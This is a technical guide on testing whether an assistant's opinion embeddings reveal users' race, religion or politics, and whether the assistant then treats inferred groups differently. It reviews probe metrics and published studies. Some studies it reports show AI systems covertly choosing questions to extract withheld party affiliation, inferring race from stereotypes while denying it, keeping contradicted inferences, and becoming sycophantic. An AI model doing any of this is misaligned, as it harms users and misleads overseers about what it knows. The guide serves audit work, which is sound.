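Sensitivity is the share of a group's members whom the probe identifies as members, and specificity is the share of non-members whom it identifies as non-members. For two groups, balanced accuracy is the average of the two:

Balanced accuracy = (sensitivity + specificity) / 2.

Balanced accuracy for more than two groups is the average of the accuracies for each group, so guessing scores 50% for two groups and 33% for three. When Feng and colleagues predicted which of three age groups people belonged to from embeddings based on film ratings, their attacker scored 57% to 62%, depending on the recommendation model. It scored only 33% to 34% on one set of music-listening embeddings, but still predicted gender from those embeddings with 62% to 68% balanced accuracy. A chance-level result for one attribute is therefore weak evidence about whether others can be recovered.

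Balanced accuracy depends on the probability threshold at which the probe starts to answer "member". The area under the curve (AUC) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen member a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 0.5. If two members score 0.9 and 0.6 and two non-members score 0.7 and 0.2, the member scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

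Total variation distance (TV) describes the data instead of a particular probe. If *P*(*z*) is the share of members with record *z* and *Q*(*z*) is the share of non-members with that record, then

TV = ½ Σ |*P*(*z*) − *Q*(*z*)|.

It is 0 if the two groups have identical distributions and 1 if they don't overlap at all. The latent group number makes a simple example, with invented figures:

| Latent group | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
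|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 30% | 25% | 15% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Non-members | 10% | 15% | 15% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The differences add up to 60 percentage points, so the TV is half that, or 0.30. The best strategy is to guess "member" for latent groups 1 and 2 and "non-member" for the rest. This is correct for 55% of members and 75% of non-members, or 65% on average. Guessing "member" for latent group 3 as well would give the same average.

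The general rule follows from the same reasoning. When the two groups are equally common, the best guess for each record is the group in which it is more frequent, and the resulting accuracy is ½ Σ max(*P*(*z*), *Q*(*z*)). The larger of two numbers equals half their sum plus half their difference, so

best possible accuracy = (1 + TV) / 2.

When the groups differ in size, the same formula gives the best possible balanced accuracy.

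An observed accuracy therefore sets a minimum for the distance. In *Coming apart?*, Bertrand and Kamenica (2020) used Americans' social attitudes in 2016 to predict whether they were White, and were right 75.4% of the time on equal numbers of White and non-White people. This implies a TV of at least 2 × 0.754 − 1, or about 0.51, apart from sampling error. The distance could be greater, because a better classifier might be more accurate. For the same reason, a probe that scores 50% does not show that the distance is zero.

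### Rare groups

A probe can have good balanced accuracy and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose 120 of the assistant's 1,000 users belong to a religious minority, and a probe has 75% sensitivity and 75% specificity. It would correctly flag 90 members of the minority and incorrectly flag 220 other users, so about 71% of the people it flags would not belong to the minority.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
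|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| Non-members | 220 | 660 | 880 |
| Total | 310 | 690 | 1,000 |

Only 90 of the 310 flagged users, or 29%, belong to the group. The probe classifies 750 of the 1,000 users correctly. A program that always answered "no" would classify 880 correctly, for a raw accuracy of 88%, but it would never identify a member, and its balanced accuracy would be 50%.

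Flagged users are still almost seven times as likely as unflagged users to belong to the minority (29% against 4%). If the assistant treated flagged users worse, it would do so to 75% of the minority and 25% of everyone else, although most of the people affected would not belong to the minority.

Someone could also use the probe to estimate the group's share of users in a particular town. If the error rates are the same there and the probe flags 40% of users, the group's share is (0.40 − 0.25) / (0.75 − 0.25), or 30%. With enough users, the estimate can be quite precise because individual errors largely cancel out.

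An average may also hide a few users whose group membership the probe predicts with near certainty. The assessor should check how many of the highest-scoring users, perhaps the top 1%, belong to the group.

### Finding the source of the leakage

Once a test has found leakage, the assessor can change the inputs and repeat it. Results for the example assistant might look like this (the figures are invented):

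| What the probe receives | Balanced accuracy for race |
|---|---|
| Embedding of all 20 stances | 75% |
| Embedding without the 4 questions on policing and guns | 67% |
| Embedding of only those 4 questions | 70% |
| Embedding without the 3 questions on religion | 74% |
| Embedding of 5 randomly chosen stances | 62% |
| Latent group number | 65% |

To drop a topic, the assessor has to refit the embedding without that topic's questions, since each coordinate mixes information from all the questions. Testing each topic alone is also useful, because a small drop in the score after removing a topic doesn't mean that the topic reveals little. In the example, removing the four questions on policing and guns lowers the score by only 8 points, yet the score is 70% with those questions alone, so the other questions must contain much of the same information.

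Varying the number of known answers shows how soon a new user's embedding begins to reveal their race. Extra answers can make predictions much more accurate. In American data from 2009, Bertrand and Kamenica could predict a person's ideology with 57% accuracy from whether they watched *The O'Reilly Factor*, the television programme that best separated liberals from conservatives, and with 71% accuracy from all the programmes they watched. For the assistant, the assessor should repeat the test with several random sets of 5, 10 and 15 stances, because one set might happen to include the most revealing questions.

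Comparing the embedding with the group number shows how much information the grouping discards. The system calculates the group number from the embedding, so the best possible guess from the number can't be better than the best possible guess from the embedding. If a probe does better with the number, the embedding probe is probably too weak or has too little training data. In the invented results, the probe reaches 65% with the group number and 75% with the embedding, so someone who obtains the embedding backups can infer more than a marketing analyst with the monthly report.

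### How the test goes wrong

| Mistake | Likely effect on the score | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| The same person is in the training and test data | Too high | The probe can predict random labels, and its score falls when the assessor splits by person |
| Questions about party are among the inputs | High for party, for a trivial reason | One or two questions alone score almost as high as the full set |
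| The probe is weak | Too low | A non-linear probe or more training data raises the score |
| The group is too small | Unreliable in either direction | The interval is wide, and the score changes a lot from one split to the next |
| The labels are themselves inferred | Too high or too low | The score changes when the assessor uses people's own answers |

An assessor who takes a weak probe's low score as proof of safety may miss leakage. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect test questions in a model's training data, notes that a failed linear probe shows only that the property isn't linearly decodable at that point in the model. Before relying on a low score, the assessor can check whether the same probe recovers something the embedding certainly contains, such as users' stated views on gun laws. If it can't, its low score for race isn't evidence that race can't be recovered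 from the embedding.

If the company stores answers to questions about party, the high score reflects a real risk, so the assessor should report the score with and without those questions.

Labels inferred by a language model can also distort the test by leaving out the harder cases. *Polarization by Default* (2026) used models to infer users' gender, political leaning and minority status from their posts, with instructions to answer "unknown" when there was too little evidence. This precaution is sensible, but the users who get a label are mostly those whose posts make the answer clear. If an embedding comes from the same posts, a probe will probably do better on these users than on users in general.

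A model may also miss a whole group. In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025), one of the models labelled no account as female and did not correctly identify the politics of any conservative account. An assessor using labels like these could not measure leakage for women, because no account in the test data would be labelled female.

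## Published results on predicting race, religion and politics from opinions

Bertrand and Kamenica's classifier used Americans' survey answers from 2016 to tell white from non-white respondents correctly 75% of the time and liberals from conservatives 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Of the studies discussed here, theirs is the best guide to what an assessor might find. There is much less evidence on religion. Most other studies start from film ratings, purchases or Facebook activity instead of opinions, and none of those discussed here looked for race or religion in an opinion embedding that steers a language model.

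### Bertrand and Kamenica's method

The data came from the General Social Survey, which has asked Americans about their attitudes since 1972. Bertrand and Kamenica used 83 questions that appeared in each of 18 survey years between 1976 and 2016, and kept only respondents aged 20 to 64. They turned each possible answer into a yes-or-no variable. A question about spending on foreign aid, for example, became separate variables for "too much", "too little" and "about right".

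For each year, they drew equal numbers of people from the two groups, trained on 70% of them and tested on the rest. They used three learners: an elastic net (a linear regression that shrinks the weights of unhelpful inputs), a regression tree (which splits people by one answer after another) and a random forest (which averages many trees). Each learner estimated the probability that a person belonged to a group, and a further regression weighted and combined the three estimates. They classified the person as a member if the combined estimate was above one half. They repeated the procedure for 500 random draws and averaged the results. Because the groups were the same size, the accuracies are comparable with balanced accuracy.

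| Groups compared | People in each draw | 1976 | 1996 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White and non-white | 228 | 80.1% | 75.9% | 75.4% |
| Liberal and conservative | 552 | 68.5% | 74.2% | 81.0% |
| Top and bottom quarter by income | 394 | 74.8% | 75.5% | 76.8% |
| Some college, and high school or less | 650 | 71.1% | 72.6% | 72.0% |
| Men and women | 984 | 73.1% | 70.2% | 69.2% |

### Race

The 75.4% for race does not come from opinions alone. Some of the 83 questions ask about party, past votes, religious denomination or health, and one asks whether people of another race live in the respondent's neighbourhood. Bertrand and Kamenica also repeated the prediction with one topic at a time, which is more useful to an assessor:

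| Topic of the questions | Race, 1976 | Race, 2016 | Ideology, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law enforcement and guns | 62.3% | 70.3% | 67.3% |
| Politics and religion (for ideology, religion only) | 72.7% | 61.8% | 62.5% |
| Civil liberties | 48.9% | 58.7% | 57.7% |
| Government spending | 74.3% | 56.9% | 71.4% |
| Marriage, sex and abortion | 58.9% | 55.2% | 75.2% |
| Life and trust in other people | 71.0% | 54.1% | 58.3% |
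| Confidence in institutions | 56.2% | 54.0% | 68.3% |

In 2016, the 10 questions on law enforcement and guns predicted race almost as well (70.3%) as all 83 questions did (75.4%). The 10 questions cover the courts, cannabis, the death penalty, gun permits and when a police officer may hit someone. All of them ask for an opinion except one, which asks whether there is a gun at home, so 70.3% is probably the better benchmark for an assistant that stores opinions.

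The topics that best predict race have changed. Views on government spending were the best predictor in 1976 but did only slightly better than guessing in 2016, while views on law enforcement became more predictive. The make-up of the groups also changed, and Bertrand and Kamenica deliberately did not correct for this. A company therefore can't rely on an old leakage test, even if its questions have stayed the same.

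The study's scores are probably too high because of how it handled missing answers. Many of the survey's questions go to only about two-thirds of respondents. Bertrand and Kamenica filled the gaps by drawing at random from the answers of other people in the same group, so the inputs contain information about the label being predicted. For example, if 70% of white respondents supported the death penalty, a white respondent with no answer had a 70% chance of counting as a supporter.

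Filled-in answers can reveal more than real ones. Suppose each person gives the same answer to three similar questions, and 60% of one group and 40% of the other say yes. The three answers then reveal no more than one of them, and the best guess of a person's group is right 60% of the time. Three answers drawn independently from the group's distribution would raise that to about 65%. Random filling also breaks up real combinations of answers, which could lower the score, but it probably raises the score overall.

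The small sample, by contrast, may have lowered accuracy, because each draw left only about 160 people for training, with hundreds of yes-or-no variables, and the learners could have missed real patterns. It also makes the results imprecise. Every draw for 1976 used the same 114 non-white respondents, which alone leaves an uncertainty of about 4 percentage points either way, and the study reports no confidence intervals. The 48.9% accuracy for civil liberties in 1976, which is worse than guessing, illustrates this imprecision.

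The study compared white with non-white respondents, grouping Black, Asian and Native American people together. It did not use the survey's separate question on Hispanic origin, so Hispanic respondents may be in either group. An assessor can't use its results to determine whether opinions reveal that a user is, say, Asian American.

For the example assistant, a balanced accuracy of about 70% for race would not be surprising if the 20 stances include policing and guns. At that accuracy, if a group makes up a tenth of users, about four in five of the people a probe flags as members would still be non-members. A score near 90% would be a reason to check whether one of the questions reveals race too directly or whether the same people appear in both the training and test data.

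Purchases may reveal more than opinions do. Bertrand and Kamenica used a different survey to predict race from thousands of products and brands that people bought, used or owned, and accuracy rose from about 79% in 1992 to 87% in 2016. Owning a pet and buying baking products were among the signs that someone was white. That survey supplied 4,150 people per draw instead of 228, so the gap between 87% for purchases and 75.4% for opinions overstates the difference. If an assistant also helps with shopping, its purchase records should still be tested separately.

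### Politics

Bertrand and Kamenica found that accuracy in predicting ideology rose from 68.5% in 1976 to 81.0% in 2016. They excluded questions on party, voting and ideology itself, as well as people who called themselves moderate. Leaving out moderates makes the task easier than it would be for an assistant whose users include them.

Views on government spending and on marriage, sex and abortion predicted ideology well in 2016 but barely predicted race. Dropping the questions on policing and guns might therefore reduce what an embedding reveals about race but preserve most of what it reveals about politics.

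In *Recommending with an Agenda*, Bhagat, Weinsberg and colleagues (2013) predicted whether 992 Americans were Democrats or Republicans from their ratings of 50 television shows. Four classifiers reached AUCs of 0.74 to 0.78. If the classifier scores in both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, these AUCs correspond to a balanced accuracy of about 67% to 71%.

Their main interest was a recommender system that chooses its questions in order to find out something the user has withheld. It learns from users who have disclosed their party, and models user *i*'s rating of show *j* as

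*r*ᵢⱼ = *u*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ + *z*ⱼₜ + noise,

where *u*ᵢ and *v*ⱼ are the embeddings of the user and the show, and *z*ⱼₜ is an adjustment for how party *t* rates that show. For a new user, the system works out which party makes the ratings so far more probable. It then asks about the show whose rating would, on average, leave the smallest chance of a wrong guess.

A much simpler method worked about as well for party, which was to ask first about the shows with the largest gap between the two parties' adjustments. In tests on the television data and two sets of film ratings, the adaptive questions led to recommendations about as accurate as those from questions in random order, so users would have had little reason to suspect anything. The assistant's welcome quiz could work the same way. An assessor should therefore ask how the company chose its questions, as well as what the answers reveal.

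### Religion, and countries other than the United States

Bertrand and Kamenica used religion only as an input. Questions about denomination, attendance at services and belief predicted ideology no better than guessing in 1976 (50.9% accuracy), but were 62.5% accurate in 2016. This association means that ideology can also help predict religion, but the accuracy could be quite different, because there are many religions and some have few members.

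A survey of advertising research, *Privacy in targeted advertising on mobile devices*, cites a study that predicted religion and political views from search queries, using models trained on Facebook Likes. A search for service times at a mosque is much more direct evidence of religion than a view on abortion, so success with queries would be weak evidence that the same could be done with an embedding of 20 stances. VISTA's main direction of variation ran from secular to religious values, which is a better reason to expect leakage. But Xu and colleagues only compared people's positions along that direction and did not try to predict which religion anyone belonged to.

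Because of these gaps, an assessor has no benchmark for religion. If a probe scores low at identifying members of a Muslim or Jewish minority, opinions may be weak predictors of membership, or the training data may have included too few members.

Evidence from outside the United States is also limited. *ExpertIVS* covered several countries, but its accuracies are averaged over several traits, so they provide little information about race or religion. Bertrand and Kamenica cite work by Alesina, Tabellini and Trebbi, who found that differences in social attitudes between European Union countries grew somewhat from the early 1980s to 2010. This is relevant to British assessors because national origin is a protected trait in Britain, but differences between countries don't show how accurately anyone could guess an individual's origin.

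American results may also be misleading about which questions matter in other countries. In Northern Ireland, for example, someone's view on Irish unification would probably predict whether they have a Catholic or Protestant background better than most questions in an American survey would. Each country therefore needs a separate test, with labels that fit that country.

### Gender, age and income

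Opinions predicted gender less well than they predicted race or ideology in 2016, with an accuracy of 69.2%. Most of the other evidence on gender and age comes from recommender systems. Feng and colleagues trained three recommendation models on each of several datasets and tried to predict users' attributes from the embeddings:

| Data behind the embeddings | Users | Gender (guessing: 50%) | Age in three groups (guessing: 33%) |
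|---|---|---|---|
| Film ratings, MovieLens | 6,040 | 70–75% | 57–62% |
| Music listening, LFM-2B | 19,972 | 62–68% | 33–34% |
| Music listening, Last.fm | 130,046 | 71–73% | 54–58% |

Age was impossible to recover from the LFM-2B music embeddings but fairly easy to recover from the Last.fm ones. One possible reason is that Last.fm has about 545 listening records per item and LFM-2B only about 28, so a model can learn much more about what each Last.fm item has in common with others. The example assistant has only 20 questions and many users, which makes it more like Last.fm in this respect, so the LFM-2B result should give its designers little reassurance.

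The choice of probe also affected accuracy. On film embeddings, a decision tree identified gender 64% of the time, while a support vector machine and a small neural network both reached 75%. An assessor who tried only the decision tree would have missed almost half of the measured improvement over guessing.

Income is not usually a protected attribute, but it may help explain why a probe can predict race. Bertrand and Kamenica distinguished the richest quarter of households from the poorest with 76.8% accuracy in 2016, and whether someone voted and whether they trusted other people were among the best single predictors. They ignored the middle half of the population, where people are harder to tell apart. In *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019) predicted the incomes of 2,623 Americans from their Likes and status updates. The predictions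 had a correlation of up to 0.43 with actual income, accounting for up to about 18% of its variation. If the members of a racial group in the company's data are poorer than other users, a probe for race may partly be detecting income. The leakage would still be real, but its source affects which remedies would work.

Someone who steals recommendation data may not need to predict a user's race or religion if they can identify the user and look it up elsewhere. Beková and Alves (2026), in *Encoded but Exposed*, matched embeddings of film descriptions to the films they described. When the embeddings also contained the titles, an attacker with a list of 1,000 titles nearly always ranked the right film first. They then found that a few known ratings could be enough to identify a particular user in the data.

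### What language models infer from text

An assistant usually learns opinions from conversations, which may reveal more than the stances extracted from them. *Privacy in targeted advertising on mobile devices* describes a study of 71,000 blogs that inferred the writers' gender and age partly from their use of function words and parts of speech. The assistant's conversation log contains such clues, and the model's activations may too, but a table of stances does not.

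*CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) tested whether language models can recognise an online community by its preferences. It used 12,149 test items built from posts and comments in 6,919 Reddit communities. In one task, a model received a post, roughly four possible replies and an estimate of each reply's share of the community's support, and had to choose the community from a list of written profiles. Accuracy ranged from 29% for DeepSeek-R1 to 84% for GPT-4o. The paper does not report how many communities each list contained, so it is unclear how accurate guessing would be.

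When Lin and Wei removed the support figures and left only the text, most models kept at least 85% of their accuracy. GPT-4o kept 92% of its accuracy, scoring about 78%. The models were apparently recognising communities mostly by topic and wording. For example, a post about seasoning tofu suggests a vegetarian cooking group whichever reply its members prefer. The high scores are therefore weak evidence that preferences reveal membership. The test also covered whole communities, whereas an assessor needs to know about individual users.

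Activations can reveal attributes as well. Some companies split a language model across several machines, which pass activations to one another instead of the user's text. In *Privacy Risks of Intermediate Representations*, Lyu, Cao and colleagues (2026) recovered sensitive attributes from these activations by comparing them with the model's representations of candidate answers. The attack needed no labelled examples. At best, its first choice was correct in 98% to 99.7% of cases, depending on the dataset.

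Those results are far better than any researchers have achieved with opinions, but the attack probably solves an easier problem. It includes a step for matching words the model has split into pieces, which suggests that the attribute is often written in the text. Recovering "Catholic" from the activations for a message that contains the word is different from inferring it from a view on abortion. The finding still matters for the inventory, because a company that sends activations to a supplier may be disclosing everything the user has written.

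### The missing test

The closest precedent for a probe on an opinion embedding is a 2013 study of Facebook Likes by Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel. *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* describes how they started with 55,000 possible Likes, covering photos, sports, books, websites and much else. They used singular value decomposition, a relative of the matrix factorisation described earlier, to reduce these to 100 numbers per user, and then predicted traits from those numbers. According to *Toward Psychoinformatics*, the study covered over 58,000 users and predicted sexuality, ethnicity and political attitudes in more than 80% of cases.

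That result shows that compressing a person's preferences into a short list of numbers doesn't necessarily remove information about ethnicity. But it is a poor benchmark for the assistant, because a Like for a musician or a local restaurant is not an opinion on public policy, and few users will give an assistant as many signals as they once gave Facebook. It is also hard to tell from a single figure for three traits how well each prediction compares with guessing.

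None of these studies tried to predict an individual's race from an embedding of their opinions. Li and colleagues came close by describing the racial and party make-up of their six opinion clusters. Bertrand and Kamenica worked with answers but had no embedding, and Feng and colleagues had embeddings of tastes in films and music rather than opinions.

The result of the test is hard to predict. Compressing a person's answers into an embedding may discard some of the information about race, but it can also make the rest easier to extract. A probe with 16 inputs needs far fewer labelled people than one with hundreds, so it might predict race more accurately from the embedding than Bertrand and Kamenica's models did from the raw answers.

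Researchers could run this test with existing data from the General Social Survey, which records race, religion and, since 2000, Hispanic origin. They would fit an embedding to the opinion questions, excluding those on party, denomination and the neighbourhood. They would leave missing answers blank, since matrix factorisation does not need them. They could then train one probe on the embedding and another on the original answers, and report the results separately for each racial and religious group with enough members.

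## Test whether the assistant treats inferred groups differently

An assessor has to look at the assistant's answers to find out whether it uses the information a leakage test found. The leakage result still matters because it puts an upper limit on the gap between groups that a record can cause.

In the earlier example of six latent groups, 55% of a minority's members and 25% of other users were in groups 1 and 2. Suppose that, when users ask about credit cards, the assistant mentions the cheapest suitable one to 80% of those in groups 1 and 2 and to 90% of those in the other four. Members then hear about the card 84.5% of the time and non-members 87.5% of the time. This 3-point gap is the 10-point difference between the latent groups multiplied by the total variation distance of 0.30. If the group number is the only thing about a user that affects the answer, then

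gap between members and non-members ≤ TV × (highest rate in any latent group − lowest rate).

With a TV of 0.05, the gap could not exceed 5 points even if one latent group always heard about the card and another never did. A TV of 0.30 allows a larger gap, but the gap appears only if the assistant answers the latent groups differently. Three kinds of test can show whether it does:

| Test | What the assessor does | What a difference shows | What remains unknown |
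|---|---|---|---|
| Matched users | Gives otherwise identical invented users different opinions | The opinions changed the answer | Whether the assistant inferred a race or party along the way |
| Intervention | Changes the record or the activations and keeps the request the same | That part of the system can change the answer | Whether it does so in ordinary use |
| Real accounts | Collects answers to the same questions from real users | Groups receive different answers in practice | Why they do |

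### Matched users

Researchers who study hiring discrimination send employers near-identical applications under names that suggest different races. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) applied this method to six AI systems available in mid-2026. The 7,500 scripted conversations differed only in the topic and the user's opinion of it. In each conversation, the user expressed a view over several turns, asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?" and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Timoneda ran 50 conversations on each system for every combination of topic and opinion.

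Two language models scored the answers on abortion from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). GPT-5.5's answers averaged 8.4 with strongly liberal users and 4.8 with strongly conservative ones. Claude Opus 4.8 differed mainly in how often it took a position, which it did in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and about 3% of its answers to everyone else. An audit that scored refusals as neutral would have missed most of this difference. Timoneda analysed refusals separately, and counted an answer as a refusal if it listed both sides without endorsing either.

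A system might agree with a user about abortion because of what the user just wrote, without inferring anything else about them. So Timoneda also asked about gun control, which the users had not mentioned. Only Grok 4.3's answers on gun control varied with users' views on abortion. The other five systems could also place users correctly on a scale from conservative to liberal, but this ability made no detectable difference to their answers.

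Matched tests are harder to interpret for race, because an invented user has opinions but no race. If two invented users hold different views on policing and get different answers, the views caused the difference, but the system may not have associated those views with a race.

*Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* tested how stored opinions affect ChatGPT's answers. The researchers supplied opinions on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination, either as custom instructions or through conversations that ChatGPT saved as memories. They then asked eight other questions in new chats. When asked for three ways to improve America, ChatGPT included stricter border control if the custom instructions contained Republican-leaning opinions, and clean energy if they contained Democratic-leaning ones. Its answers about recent scientific developments were much the same whichever opinions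 it had been given.

These differences are plausible, but the researchers asked most questions only once per profile, so they could not separate the effect of the opinions from random variation. They also measured the share of distinct words in each pair of answers that appeared in both. This averaged 0.23 for two profiles with the same Republican-leaning opinions, one stored as memories and the other as instructions, and 0.30 for the two Democratic-leaning profiles. The average for memory profiles with opposite opinions was 0.24, so by this measure, profiles with the same opinions did not consistently get more similar answers.

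The profiles were also hard to match. ChatGPT saved the user's support for diversity programmes after one message, but it saved nothing from 20 messages opposing them until the researchers told it to remember. In the example assistant, an assessor can avoid this problem by writing stances directly into the stance table. The assessor then needs a separate test of whether the software records all opinions equally readily.

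### Changing the inferred attribute inside the model

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, looked for inferences in a model's activations and then tried to change them. They built 14,000 conversations from templates. Each began with the user's introduction, which sometimes stated their age, gender, race or socio-economic status. Over six rounds, the user then asked for advice about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. Some items were neutral, such as bread, and others were stereotypical, such as miso soup for Asian users. The study used three small models released in 2024: Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B.

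To see what a model had inferred about race, for example, the researchers added "I think the race of this user is" after the conversation and applied a linear probe to the activations. They trained the probes only on the introductions, so the probes could not have learned the stereotypes from their training data. When users who had not stated a race mentioned stereotypically Asian items, the probe classified them as Asian in 98.8% of Gemma's conversations, compared with 7.4% when the items were neutral. For Llama, the shares were 24.6% and zero.

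The models rarely disclosed these inferences when asked directly, naming the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers to questions such as "What is my race?" Indirect requests revealed more. When asked for a story about a festival from the user's culture after a conversation with stereotypically Asian content, Llama included Korean street food and K-pop. Asking an assistant what it has inferred is therefore a poor test, at least when it denies having inferred anything.

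Stating an identity reduced the effect of the stereotypes but did not always remove it. In Gemma, the cues often outweighed the stated identity for non-binary users, white users and users with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests. The probe predicted the stereotyped group in 56% to 74% of these conversations and the stated one in 24% to 39%. In Llama, the probe predicted the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time when the cues contradicted the stated one. The cues also made the stereotyped gender appear in an additional 8% to 26% of Gemma's answers to indirect questions.

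The researchers then steered the activations in several layers by adding the probe's weights for the user's stated group, multiplied by a constant. Afterwards, the model rated the stated group as most likely in more than 77% of conversations, and for many groups it did so in every conversation. Its answers also mentioned that group more often. Because the conversation was the same, the change in activations must have caused the change in the answers.

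Steering towards "no information" was much less successful. Answers to indirect questions then mentioned the stereotyped group even more often, so replacing an inference may be easier than erasing it.

Steering shows that a model can respond to information about a group, but the artificial change may be far stronger than any in a normal conversation. With very large steering constants, the answers consisted only of the group's name. A more realistic test would keep the change within the range of differences between real users. Neplenbroek and colleagues counted mentions of groups rather than measuring the quality of the advice, and they did not cover religion or politics.

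With the example assistant, an assessor can run a simpler test by assigning Chloe to each of the six latent groups in turn, sending the same request each time and comparing the answers. Any consistent difference comes from the group number.

Changing what her embedding reveals about race is harder, because the embedding consists of opinions. Suppose a linear probe for a racial minority has weights (4, −2) and a constant of −4. The assessor can move Chloe's embedding in the direction that raises the probe's estimate, and compare this with a move of the same length that leaves the estimate unchanged:

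| Chloe's embedding | Estimated probability of membership | Predicted support for gun laws | Predicted support for benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: (0.9, 0.3) | 27% | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Moved in the probe's direction: (1.1, 0.2) | 50% | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Moved equally far at a right angle: (1.0, 0.5) | 27% | 0.80 | 0.85 |

Both moves raise her predicted support for gun laws by about the same amount, but only the first changes the estimate of her race. If the first move changes recommendations more than the second across many users, the assistant probably responds to the pattern of opinions that distinguishes the racial groups. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the moves change her other opinions by different amounts.

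### Real accounts

For *Personalization Double Binds*, Wang, Beeghly and colleagues asked 800 Americans in April and May 2025 to paste 13 standard questions into their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts and return the answers. Half used each assistant. The sample had equal numbers of Black women, Black men, White women and White men. Four questions came from tests of knowledge and ethics, and seven asked for recommendations, such as films or haircuts. The other two asked about credit cards and neighbourhoods, because American law prohibits some forms of discrimination in lending and housing.

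For each question, the researchers compared how often two groups received each recommendation and tested the difference by shuffling the group labels 10,000 times. They planned 22 comparisons in advance and corrected for the number of tests.

Most comparisons showed no significant difference. Both chatbots recommended different haircuts to men and women. Gemini's recommendations of credit cards and neighbourhoods also differed by gender. Women tended to get cards with lower annual fees and neighbourhoods with lower median incomes, although the differences in fees and incomes were small. A lower fee may also be an advantage, so it would take a closer look at the cards to tell whether women got worse advice. (Whether such a difference is unlawful is a separate question.)

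The study cannot show why the recommendations differed. Gemini personalised its answers using search history, and men and women may have searched for different things or lived in different places. The lack of racial differences is limited evidence of equal treatment, because 162 of the 400 ChatGPT users had no saved memories, which were the main basis for personalisation in that version. Including them would have diluted any effect among users who had a profile.

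Field tests can correct exaggerated results from artificial ones. When the researchers added "Keep in mind that I am Black" to the question about films, GPT-4o mini always recommended *Black Panther*, compared with 6% of the time for users described as White. Among the 400 real ChatGPT users, half of them Black, only one received that recommendation. Matched tests should therefore use profiles that resemble those of real users.

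An earlier version of the paper, *Personalization in Practice*, reported the same differences in haircuts, credit cards and neighbourhoods. The later version puts more emphasis on how little the chatbots personalised by race and gender, and moves most of the privacy material to an appendix.

It also develops what Wang and colleagues call a double bind, in which personalisation exposes some users to stereotypes, but turning it off leaves them with generic answers that may suit other people better. In a separate survey of 1,200 people, Black respondents were more worried than White respondents about both stereotyped answers (6.4 against 3.6 out of 10) and generic ones (6.2 against 4.8). Women were more worried than men about both.

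Identical answers may not be equally useful to every group. ChatGPT recommended both Italian and Mexican food to 378 of 387 users and Ethiopian food to only four, so a test that compares answers between groups would find almost nothing wrong. To detect worse service in this case, an assessor needs people from each group to rate the same answer.

### When the inference is wrong

A person the assistant wrongly assigns to a group can lose a useful answer, just as a real member can. A false inference may also produce irrelevant advice. In the field study, ChatGPT recommended Grindr, a dating app used mainly by queer men, to 60 people, only two of whom identified as queer men.

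An assessor needs to compare answers by inferred group as well as actual group, because comparing only by actual group can hide part of this harm. The probe in the earlier example flagged 75% of a religious minority and 25% of other users. If the assistant withheld an option from everyone flagged, the rate of withholding would differ by 100 percentage points between flagged and unflagged users, but by only 50 between members and non-members.

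Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, measured how often models make unsupported claims about users. For their benchmark, MirageBench, they gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented people and set six tasks, such as choosing a birthday present or describing the person's home. A separate model judged the resulting 143,616 claims and rated 35% to 49% of each model's claims as going beyond the facts given. On average, it rated 31.1% of claims as having no basis at all and 10.5% as relying on stereotypes, such as the claim that a software engineer lives in a modern, functional flat.

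These figures count every unsupported claim, even those that happened to be true, so they are not error rates. The tasks also encouraged the models to invent details. The rate was 58% when the models had to describe a home, which they could hardly do from three unrelated facts, and 27% when they had to choose a present. When they only had to list what they could infer, the judge rejected 0.7% to 4.6% of the inferences.

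Invented details are a more serious problem if the assistant saves them. In a pilot with two fictional users, GPT-5.5 accumulated an average of 125 inferred attributes after eight rounds of conversation. It kept "urban professional lifestyle" for someone who later described visiting a big city for the first time. Sun and colleagues had instructed the models to retain earlier attributes, which exaggerates the accumulation, but they found no case in which a model withdrew an inference because the user had contradicted it.

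The simplest check is to ask users. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) had participants rate how accurately a chatbot described their political views, with a separate option for responses that inferred no views. The company could show volunteers its predictions of their stances, such as Chloe's 0.69 on gun laws, and compare the assistant's answers before and after they correct any mistakes.

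### Side effects of adapting a model to a group

A company could also train a separate version of its model for each latent group. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* that this can change behaviour unrelated to the group's opinions, including sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. They used answers from OpinionQA to adapt four small models to 13 American groups defined by politics, gender, education, income or marital status. They then gave the models requests with no clues to the user's group. Some were posts by people whom an online community had judged to be in the wrong, and others were factual questions on which the user challenged the model's answer.

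The training method that best matched the groups' opinions also affected these answers. In all four cases, versions adapted to Republicans validated the people in the posts less than the original models did, while versions adapted to Democrats validated them more in three of the four. The Democratic versions also abandoned fewer correct answers when the user challenged them. A user's latent group could therefore affect whether the assistant keeps to a correct answer, even if the company only meant to match the group's opinions.

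A single sycophancy score would have hidden much of this, because 50% to 70% of the changes cancelled out in the average, so the assessor should report each kind of behaviour separately. Zhao and colleagues trained each version only once and did not test racial or religious groups. Their results therefore show that such side effects can occur, but not how large they would be for the example assistant.

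### A test plan for the example assistant

The assessor creates pairs of test accounts with identical stances copied from real users. One account in each pair goes into latent group 1 or 2, where the racial minority is over-represented, and the other into one of groups 3 to 6. Both send the same requests in new conversations:

| Request | Differences that suggest worse service | Differences that may be welcome |
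|---|---|---|
| Can my landlord raise the rent by 20%? | Wrong or missing facts | Tone |
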